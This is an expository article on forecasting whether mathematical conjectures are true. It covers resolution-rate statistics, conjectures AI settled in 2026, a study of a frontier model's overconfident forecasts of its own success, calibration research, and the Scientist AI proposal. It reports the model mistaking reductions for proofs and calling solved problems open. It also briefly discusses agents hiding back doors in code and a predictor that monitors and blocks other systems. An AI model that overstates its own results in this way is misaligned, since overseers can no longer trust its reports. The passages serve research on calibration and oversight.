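Many of the proposed counterexamples were extremely simple, such as a ring of five linked points, a network with a single point, and the trivial group, which has only one element. A model rated about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. It also judged that a significant portion of them probably exploited a mistake or a missing condition in the printed conjecture. One conjecture had apparently omitted by mistake the requirement that a geometric object be projective or proper, which prevents it from having missing points. By contrast, the model rated five of Astra Pro's six counterexamples as nontrivial.

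Such a counterexample refutes the printed statement but not the idea behind it, so the two need separate credences. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the idea but thinks there is a 25% chance that the printed statement omits a condition it needs to be true. If the omission is independent of whether the idea is right, the credence in the printed statement should be 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. A predictor that outputs "60%" without specifying which claim it applies to could mislead a researcher who cares only about the idea.

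Missing context is hard to restore automatically. Jenne and colleagues used a model to extract the definitions and assumptions each conjecture needs. Even after they improved the instructions and tried stronger models, a reviewing model often flagged the extracts as incomplete. Authors may state an assumption only in the introduction, or leave it out because everyone in the subfield takes it for granted.

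A formal version of a conjecture can also be too easy to satisfy. Vaught's conjecture, in logic, says roughly that the number of different countable structures obeying a given set of axioms is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between these two. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems for testing AI, reports that its reviewers rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture that concerned only sizes, because it follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. The standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, so they cannot refute this version either. A forecaster could therefore rule out a refutation without knowing anything about the conjecture logicians care about.

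Even well-known lists contain errors of this kind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report correcting a misprint in problem 1041 and finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Problem 728 was so vague that an AI system solved one version before anyone was sure what Erdős had meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), forum participants then agreed on the intended version, and AI solved that one too.

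Computer-checked proofs do not remove this problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof checker compares a proof with the statement in the file, and someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended claim. The paper also describes an AI study of 700 Erdős problems that classified 13 as addressed. In eight of those, the system had found an existing solution in the literature. A model with web access may likewise assign a high probability to a claim only because it has found the answer.

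### How long conjectures stay open

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's analysis for the research group AI Impacts, estimates how long conjectures stay open. It uses the dates when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and, in some cases, settled. Open conjectures have no final age, so the analysis uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for incomplete lifetimes. If 100 conjectures reach the age of 50 unsolved and mathematicians settle two of them in the following year, the estimated chance of staying open through that year is 98%. Multiplying the chances for successive years gives the survival curve. A conjecture that is 50 years old today counts up to that age and then drops out of the calculation.

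The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, so mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of the open conjectures each year and 5.8% in ten years. Bergal lists several reasons for caution, including that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that conjectures may become famous because they are hard.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, 60 of which had been solved. They fitted a solution rate of about 0.01 a year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. They thought the list was missing many conjectures that had lasted only a few years or decades. They also doubted that the data could support a meaningful conclusion, because the number of mathematicians had grown so much.

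They nevertheless gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, and said that this allowed for the growing number of mathematicians. A constant rate of 0.01 per year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, gives the same figure (1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%). But by 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only 11%.

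A simpler method uses nothing but the age of each conjecture. Laplace's rule of succession says that after s successes in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year without a solution is a failed trial, a conjecture that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of falling in the next one. The chance that it falls within k years is

1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = k/(n + k + 1).

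Sempere's *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures* considers a conjecture posed in 1970 and still unsolved in 2022. With n = 52 years, Laplace's formula gives a 3/56 chance, or 5.4%, of a solution within the next three years. Over the same three years, it gives 50% for a conjecture from 2020 and 1.1% for Goldbach's, which dates from 1742.

In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere applied the rule to 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in November 2022. The table compares the result with the number of solutions the two constant rates would predict for the same list.

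| Expected solutions among 206 conjectures | In 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 117 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Rate of 0.01 a year | 6.1 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Laplace's rule | 10.7 | 17.2 | 31.2 |
| Laplace's rule, 90% interval | 6 to 16 | 11 to 24 | 23 to 40 |

Sempere planned to check the list after three, five and ten years. The first check was due in late 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published it.

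The methods' estimates differ by a factor of almost three, even though they all draw on conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia. Laplace's rule also has the weakness that its answer depends on the unit of time. In an example from the research organisation Epoch AI, ten years have passed without an earthquake, and the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if one trial is a decade but 11/21 if one trial is a year. For a conjecture that is already 52 years old, changing from years to months raises the three-year chance only slightly, from 5.36% to 5.45%.

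### Why the old rates failed in 2026

All these methods assume that next year's mathematicians will be about as capable as last year's, or will improve slowly, which stopped being true in 2026. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all found by one unreleased model for the equivalent of about $2,000 in tokens. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results in the company's October release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen. At the AI Impacts rate, it would take mathematicians a year to settle about 24 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried. The comparison is rough because most of these problems were less famous than the ones on Wikipedia.

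A list of famous conjectures gives a fairer comparison. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a play-money prediction market, uses Wikipedia's list from August 2025. At least four of the 129 were resolved in 2026: the Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian conjecture, the invariant subspace problem and the Unique Games Conjecture. For a list of this size, a half-life of 117 years implies 0.8 solutions a year, and an annual rate of 0.01 implies 1.3. In April 2026, traders put only a 29% chance on AI solving at least one of them before 2027. If the market resolves to "yes", that forecast will have a squared error of 0.50.

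AI also makes the intervals from Laplace's rule too narrow. Sempere's simulation treats the conjectures as independent, but a stronger AI model makes all of them more likely to be solved. The number solved in three years could therefore fall far outside the range of 6 to 16, even if each probability was reasonable at the time.

The new rates vary widely with the type of problem. The models in the OpenConjecture study proposed answers to 62.5% of new conjectures, while OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of the problems it tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), researchers chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance for their difficulty and interest, and an AI system with a budget of $300 per problem solved about 3% of them. The models and budgets also differ, so these figures do not measure difficulty alone. A forecast of when someone will settle a conjecture now has to specify the solver,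 its budget and how hard others have already tried.

### Famous conjectures settled in 2026

In seven well-known cases, we can compare the outcome with earlier opinions. Two of these cases concern sets of points or numbers, and the expected answer was wrong in both.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above 0. According to the news site Tokenfeed, mathematicians long believed that arrangements resembling square grids were about the best possible. In May 2026, an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to find better ones.

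Under the sum-product conjecture, any set of n numbers must have nearly n² different sums or nearly n² different products. For example, the numbers 1 to n have only 2n − 1 different sums but many products, while the powers of 2 from 2 to 2^n have only 2n − 1 different products but many sums. Computational Complexity's *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) reports that the conjecture was widely believed. Four mathematicians disproved it for real numbers by finding sets with too few sums and too few products. It is still open for whole numbers.

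The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map is reversible as a whole if a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. This condition guarantees that the map is reversible near every point. In July, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that the map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. The two-dimensional case, which Liu says is the one experts mostly care about, is still open.

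The main question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed, or "blow up". OpenAI proved in September that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved it without a force in November. Liu does not count the September result as a solution of the Millennium Prize problem, but the official prize description allows a force in the versions that require a proof of blow-up. A forecaster who gave odds on blow-up would have had to say whether a force was allowed.

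On 20 November, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. In December, AI models settled two more questions. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes Anthropic's counterexample, and *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

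| Claim | Outcome in 2026 | Opinion or forecast beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis: the primes are spread very regularly | True | Gowers gave at least 90%. Median forecast for a solution: December 2059 |
| Navier–Stokes: smooth flows never reach infinite speed | False | Median forecasts: disproof in 2081, proof after 2121 |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture: a smooth shape that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly | False | No odds known |
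| Invariant subspace problem: every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself | False | No odds known |
| Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions, open in two | No odds known |
| Unit distance conjecture | False | Believed true, no odds known |
| Sum-product conjecture | False for real numbers, open for whole numbers | Widely believed true, no odds known |

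Only Gowers gave a direct probability that one of these claims was true. Experts or forecasters leaned toward the correct answer on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, and toward the wrong one on unit distances and the sum-product conjecture. The two errors may have the same cause, since both refutations used algebraic number theory and appeared in May, and Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days of the unit distance result.

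The figure of six false claims out of seven also depends on how the claims are worded. If the Navier–Stokes claim were "some smooth flow reaches infinite speed", it would be true. The invariant subspace problem is a question, so someone had to decide which answer to treat as the claim.

### What market prices say about truth

Most of the recorded forecasts are of dates, and these were usually far too late. In November 2025, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a median forecast of 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, one year before the proof. It also gave September 2031 for the next solution to any Millennium problem. By June 2026, Manifold traders put a 41.9% chance on AI settling the Riemann hypothesis before 2035, according to Coinrithm, a site that lists market prices. Forecasts for the near future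 did better. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* gave a 4% chance that AI would help solve the Navier–Stokes problem by the end of that year and a 2% chance for the Riemann hypothesis, and neither happened.

The market price of a bet that a claim will be proved by some date gives only a lower bound on the probability that the claim is true. The blog post *Gambling on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2006) explains that the chance of a proof by 2020 cannot exceed the chance that the hypothesis is true, because nobody can prove a false claim. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put 14% on a proof. Someone with a credence of either 20% or 99% in the hypothesis could have agreed with that price.

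Forecasts of when a conjecture will be proved and when it will be disproved can together bound its probability more tightly than either can alone. The forecasts in Metaculus' *When will the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness conjecture be proved true?* (2021) and its companion question put the median date for a proof after 2121 and for a disproof at 2081. Taken at face value, the disproof date means a 50% chance of a disproof by 2081, so the credence in smoothness could be at most 50%. The proof date adds almost no lower bound. Only 12 to 14 people answered each question, but their forecasts leaned towards the correct answer.

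Markets also have their own conditions for paying out. The market priced at 86% requires a peer-reviewed proof in a prestigious journal, but the Riemann proof came out as computer code with a short note. If no journal publishes it in time, traders who bet on "no proof" could win even though a proof exists. Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, which stood at 39% in February 2025, pays out only after recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes.

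### Scoring only what people have settled

A good forecaster can look bad if only settled conjectures are scored. Suppose that every proposed resolution in the OpenConjecture study is right and the 75 unresolved conjectures are all true, so 35% of the 200 are false. A forecaster who gives each one a 35% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.23. But 56% of the 125 settled conjectures are false, so on those alone the forecaster scores 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

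The size of this bias changes with the solver. After GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, 60% of the settled conjectures were false, compared with 35% of those that Astra Pro settled later. A forecaster's apparent record could therefore improve or worsen just because a new model came out. Famous results are also a biased sample because people hear about successes more often than failures. On the day OpenAI announced its ten August solutions, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison, 2026).

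Researchers can reduce the bias by fixing the list of claims and recording the odds before anyone tries to settle them, then keeping the unresolved claims in the score. *FrontierMath Erdős* did this for solving rates, but not for credences. When credences are scored this way, the unresolved claims leave a range of possible scores. Someone who gave each of the 200 OpenConjecture claims a 70% chance of being true would have a Brier score of 0.23 if all 75 unresolved claims are true and 0.38 if they are all false. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so even if every proposed resolution is right, we can't yet tell whether the 70% forecasts are better.

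## A frontier model's own odds on a hundred open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, recorded an AI model's forecasts of its own success on a fixed list of conjectures and included the unsolved ones in the score. On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures and estimated its probability of finding a complete proof or counterexample for each. By 1 September it had tried them all. Its average forecast for the scored conjectures was 62%, but it solved 10% of them.

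### How the model chose the problems

All the conjectures are in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes such as soap films and drumheads. Khaitan and colleagues chose this field because some of them specialise in it and could judge the answers. They asked the model for conjectures it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling within a session or two. Fifty could be obscure, but the rest had to be somewhat known in the field, so that the model could not fill the list with easy problems nobody had tried. One of the better-known conjectures is that, among all five-sided drumheads of equal area, the regular pentagon has the lowest tone. The model estimated an 85% chance that it would settle this conjecture, but it failed.

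This way of choosing problems may have inflated the forecasts. The model had to produce a hundred entries and could include only those it rated at 50% or more. If only thirty candidates deserved such a rating, it had to overrate seventy others to fill the list. Choosing the problems a forecaster rates highest also tends to pick ones it has overrated. The model might have been less overconfident about a list someone else had drawn up.

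Thirteen of the 100 problems did not count. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these solutions while compiling the list, and researchers had published the other six, though the model wrongly described five of those six problems as open. The other five excluded problems were misstated or did not pose a clear true-or-false question. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine. Researchers solved three more after the forecast date, but these count as failures because the forecasts were about what the model itself would solve. Including all 100 problems and 13 solutions would change the Brier score only from 0.351 to 0.346.

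### Checking the answers

A separate instance of the model reviewed each claimed solution. Khaitan and colleagues then had all nine proofs and four of the excluded results written in Lean, in thirteen files totaling about 13,000 lines. To check that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture, one AI model translated it back into literal English and another compared the translation with the conjecture. On an earlier draft, this check found one statement that omitted a change of scale, which would have left one of its conditions empty, and another that was missing part of its conclusion. Khaitan and colleagues corrected both.

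Lean's library does not yet cover much of geometric analysis, so the files for all nine counted solutions assume some geometric facts without proof. For example, two results about magnetic fields rely on a lemma that Lean did not check. Lean confirms the new part of each argument, but specialists have to check the assumed facts.

The counterexamples among the excluded results are more self-contained. One conjecture was that a certain weighted surface area, which counts points less the farther they are from the centre, is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. The model found that a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 has a weighted area of about 2.01. It found this while compiling the list, so the result doesn't count towards its score.

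### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

The forecasts add up to almost 54 expected solutions. Their Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. They did better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1%).

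The model was clearly overconfident, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below 61.7%. The evidence that it can rank problems is much weaker. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three, so the nine successes came from only six separate discoveries. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems in related groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Eight of the nine successes were among the obscure problems. The ninth, a better-known problem, had a forecast of 50%, the lowest allowed.

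Khaitan and colleagues also did not standardise how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling, and its ranking would look better than it should.

### What recalibration could gain

A forecaster who knew only the overall success rate could give every problem a probability of 10.3%. The Brier score would be 0.103 × 0.897, or 0.093, far better than the model's.

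Recalibration is meant to improve the forecasts by correcting the model's numbers while keeping its ranking. A Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The model's forecasts were 51.3 percentage points too high on average, and 0.513² is 0.264, so this bias accounts for three-quarters of the score. Subtracting 51.3 points from every forecast removes the bias and lowers the score to 0.087. A forecast of 85% becomes about 34%. A forecast of 50% becomes slightly negative and would have to be raised to 0%, although the model solved one of the problems it had rated at 50%.

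Another method replaces each forecast with the share solved in its band, so that 85% becomes 37.5% and 65% becomes 5.3%. This gives a score of 0.083. But it uses the outcomes to correct the forecasts of those same outcomes. A fairer test predicts each problem from the results of the other 86. (The one problem rated at 90% has no others in its band, so it gets the overall rate.)

| Forecasts | Brier score, fitted to all 87 | Brier score, each problem predicted from the other 86 |
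|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| The overall success rate for every problem | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| The model's own, minus the average error | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| The share solved in each band | 0.083 | 0.095 |

In the fairer test, correcting by band does no better than the constant forecast, and simple subtraction does only slightly better. Nearly all the available gain comes from learning that the model solves one problem in ten rather than six in ten.

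Nine successes are too few to support a finer correction. Three of the eight problems rated at 80–89% were solved, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 69% for the true rate. One fewer solution would have lowered the recalibrated forecast for that band from 37.5% to 25%.

A correction may also fail on other problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that AI models resolved 30% of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, on a budget of $50 per attempt. At $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. Applying the 10.3% rate to all 492 conjectures would give a Brier score of 0.25, about the same as forecasting 50% every time, while forecasting the correct base rate of 30% would give 0.21.

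### Reductions mistaken for proofs

According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from some simpler claim, which still needs a proof.

The model gave 90% to only one conjecture, which concerns the index of a doughnut-like surface (the number of independent ways to deform the surface that decrease its area). It reduced the question to a family of inequalities but could not prove them. It gave 85% to a similar conjecture, that a certain soap-film shape has index four, and showed that this follows if two explicit quantities have the right signs. Lean verified this reduction, but the model never established the signs. In other cases, numerical calculations gave the right sign, but the margin shrank to zero as some parameter approached an extreme value, so the calculations could not be turned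 into a proof.

A reduction can be good evidence that a conjecture is true and still leave most of the proof undone. If four inequalities remain and the model has an independent 60% chance of proving each, its chance of finishing is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A forecaster may give a number closer to 60% because every remaining step looks manageable.

### Resolving a claim and judging its truth

The model estimated the probability that it would resolve each conjecture, by either proof or counterexample, not the probability that the conjecture was true. The study therefore does not show whether a model's credences in formal alignment claims would be well calibrated.

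To measure that, researchers would have to ask a model how likely recently settled statements are to be true, without giving it access to the answers, and then score its probabilities. No published study appears to have done this with a frontier model. The nearest substitute is BrokenArXiv, a test of how models respond to true and false statements from new research papers. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Benchmarks* as part of their MathArena platform.

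In one version from March 2026, models had to classify 56 true statements and 56 altered, false versions of them.

| Model | True statements it called true | False statements it called true | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.3% | 39.3% | 71.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.4% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 58.9% | 46.9% |

Guessing would score 50% overall. All three models judged statements true too often. If half of such statements are true, a "true" verdict from Gemini should raise one's credence in a statement from 50% to only 67%.

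Newer models do much better. Since August, the false statements have been earlier claims, such as conjectures, that a new paper disproves. Dekoninck and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to try to prove 53 of these false statements and the 53 corresponding true ones, twice each, without internet access.

| Response | True statements | False statements | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
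| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 | 97% |
| Admits that its proof is incomplete | 34 | 49 | 41% |
| Rejects the statement | 2 | 55 | 4% |

Read as credences, the values in the last column have a Brier score of about 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.90 on these statements. All four responses that got the truth value wrong were to the same question, where the model relied on a "theorem" published in 1996 that the new paper had refuted.

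Most of this success comes from statements that the model believed it could prove or refute. An open alignment claim more likely belongs in the middle row, with the statements the model tried and failed to settle. On those 83 responses, a credence of 41% has a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for a credence of 50%. The model may have had more informative credences about these statements, but it wasn't asked for them.

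### Confidence on hard questions

Overconfidence on research problems fits a pattern seen on easier questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty.

In one set of questions, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official mortality tables give the true probability. The models were overconfident for the one-year range, with an average confidence of 34.2% against a true figure of 9.6%, and underconfident for the twenty-year range, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Their confidence rose too little as the range widened, a pattern also seen in people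 and known as the hard–easy effect.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models. On standard tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from −2.5 to 41 percentage points. On hard tasks, it ranged from 20 to 63 points, so every model was overconfident. The 51-point gap on the geometry conjectures is within the range for hard tasks.

Models are also biased towards their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open-weight models an answer to a multiple-choice question and asked how likely it was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the measure of confidence.

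This suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a probability. Doing so reduced average calibration error by 10 to 26 points across all three ways of measuring confidence. With conjectures, a researcher could likewise present the model's proof plan as a colleague's. That might help with reductions mistaken for proofs, but so far the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the model does not have to predict how a long investigation will go.

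### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training on mathematics problems rewards a model for a correct answer and gives it no reason to admit doubt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, instead had a model state a probability p that its answer was right. One of their rewards was

y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards solving the problem, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, stating 10% earns an average reward of 0.01, while stating 62% earns −0.26. The average is highest when p equals the true success rate.

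Their first attempt had failed. They told the model how confident it had to be before answering, and penalised wrong answers more when this threshold was higher. The model learned to refuse more questions, but the threshold had little effect on when it answered.

Stating a probability worked much better. Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improved when a model could withhold low-confidence answers. On hard competition problems, their 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The small model was worse at mathematics but better at identifying its wrong answers.

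Rewarding a model for accurate confidence during training does not remove the hard–easy effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way were still overconfident on difficult mathematics. Training the model on examples of calibrated confidence first reduced the average calibration error from 23% to 12% on one benchmark and from 52% to 31% on another. An error of 31% is still too large to take the probabilities literally.

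Training a model to predict which conjectures it will resolve requires feedback on those predictions. Developers can now get this feedback quickly, since the model in the geometry study finished its attempts in under three weeks. They could repeat such studies on thousands of conjectures and train on the results. Training a model to estimate whether a conjecture is true is harder because feedback exists only for claims that somebody has settled. The model could learn the share of true claims among those and wrongly apply it to the ones that stay open.

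### Checks that need no proof

Researchers can find some errors in a model's probabilities while every claim is still open, provided they know how the claims are related. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies.

Current models often fail such tests. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two systems about texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. Jev, a system built to give calibrated probabilities, missed the rule for negations by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, missed it by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words and by 0.293 when they came from its internal scores for "yes" and "no". By those scores, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

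Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested models on two-step questions. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so a model given the answer to the first step should be at least as confident about the second step as it is about the whole question. The main model they tested was less confident in 31% of cases. Common ways of improving calibration left these violations unchanged, so a recalibrated model may still be inconsistent in this way.

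*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) also measures the errors in money, as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against 15 models' forecasts of share prices. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two outcomes that cannot both happen, but 81.67% to the event that one or the other does. A bettor who buys the first two and sells the third gains 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the price does. Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. They were higher when the questions linked several days or several shares, as related mathematical claims are linked. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong.

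The odds on the geometry conjectures probably contain a violation of this kind. The model gave itself an 80% chance of resolving a conjecture about magnetic fields on large regions and a 70% chance of resolving another that turned out to follow from it. If the model had already identified this connection and predicted a proof of the first conjecture, it should have given the second at least 80%. Someone else who knew of the connection could have pointed out the inconsistency on 12 August, before the model had attempted either problem.

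## Scientist AI: using such a predictor in alignment research

Developers train today's language models to imitate human text and then reward them for good answers. Neither step usually trains them to give accurate probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would be trained only to do that. It would have no goals of its own, and its main output would be the probability that a statement is true, given other statements.

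### Theories and answers

The design combines a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory is weighted in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so if two theories explain the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If theories with 75% of the total weight give a new drug a 90% chance of working, and the rest give it 30%, the answer is the weighted average, 75%.

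Computing the average over every theory would take far too long, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many games as the rules can generate. The world model could similarly generate training questions for the inference machine.

They argue that a predictor with no stake in the outcome would be a safer adviser than an AI agent, which might propose code with hidden back doors. They would use the predictor to block dangerous actions by other systems and to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also lists designing safe agents among the aims of LawZero, the nonprofit now developing the system.

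### What LawZero says about mathematics

LawZero's formal account of the system, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allows statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. The training data would mark each record as a fact or as something somebody said. Proven statements and the outputs of executed programs count as facts. Before November 2026, the data could therefore have included "Riemann wrote in 1859 that this was very likely", but not "the Riemann hypothesis is true". The truth of the hypothesis would have been a hidden variable whose probability the system had to estimate.

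The system could answer directly, or it could first propose intermediate statements, such as a proof sketch, and estimate how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a sketch can be completed, and a 50% chance that the conjecture is true if it cannot. The conjecture then has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. This estimate depends heavily on judging the sketch well. If the real chance of completing it is only 10%, the answer should be 55%. The model in the geometry study often made this kind of mistake.

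Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call the part that proposes such arguments the generator. The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a separate, neutral estimator assigns the probabilities. They compare the two to the powerful but untrusted prover and the limited but trustworthy verifier in the theory behind debate.

The published work contains little else about mathematics. The 2025 proposal gives no method for assigning odds to open conjectures. The formal paper contains no experiments and does not discuss theorems about alignment schemes. It leaves safety arguments for agents built around the predictor to future work. None of the three papers on LawZero's research page reports testing a predictor on conjectures. Anyone who wants to use Scientist AI on formal alignment claims would have to design their own training and tests.

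### A target that already knows every theorem

Averaging over theories gives a useful answer about the drug because the theories make different predictions. But all theories consistent with arithmetic imply the same answer to whether 1591 is prime, so any uncertainty about such a question is logical uncertainty, which Bengio and colleagues call computational uncertainty.

The network's training target is the exact Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the prior and the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that this target may be 0 or 1 for anything that follows from the data, even if nobody has derived it. The paper argues that the network's answers approach the exact ones as computation increases, but it does not assume that the network will find such consequences. It leaves measuring the remaining gap to future work.

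Training a network towards targets of 0 and 1 can teach it to give calibrated probabilities such as 70%, provided that somebody supplies the correct answers for enough similar claims. A network with limited computation cannot tell all claims apart. Suppose ten claims look the same to it, and seven are true. It has to give all ten the same probability. The average squared error is 0.30 if it answers 100% and 0.21 if it answers 70%, which is the lowest error it can achieve.

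This also affects how researchers should measure success. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares language models' beliefs with those of an exact Bayesian reasoner, which makes sense for questions about uncertain evidence. But such a reasoner would assign a true theorem probability 1, so a model compared on that theorem alone would always score better by being more confident.

The formal paper's main accuracy guarantee concerns what it calls epistemic caution. At a tolerance of 0.1, the network fails on a question if it assigns a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the exact posterior is above 10%. The paper argues that such failures become rare as training continues. But a network that assigned 50% to every open conjecture would never fail, so caution alone does not make a network informative.

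"Rare" is also relative to the questions the system typically receives. If one question in a million is about an alignment theorem, the network could be confidently wrong about all of those theorems and still fail on only 0.0001% of questions. The paper's separate safety theorem does not cover this case either, because it concerns predictors whose errors combine to cause serious harm and excludes mistakes that result from too little data or computation.

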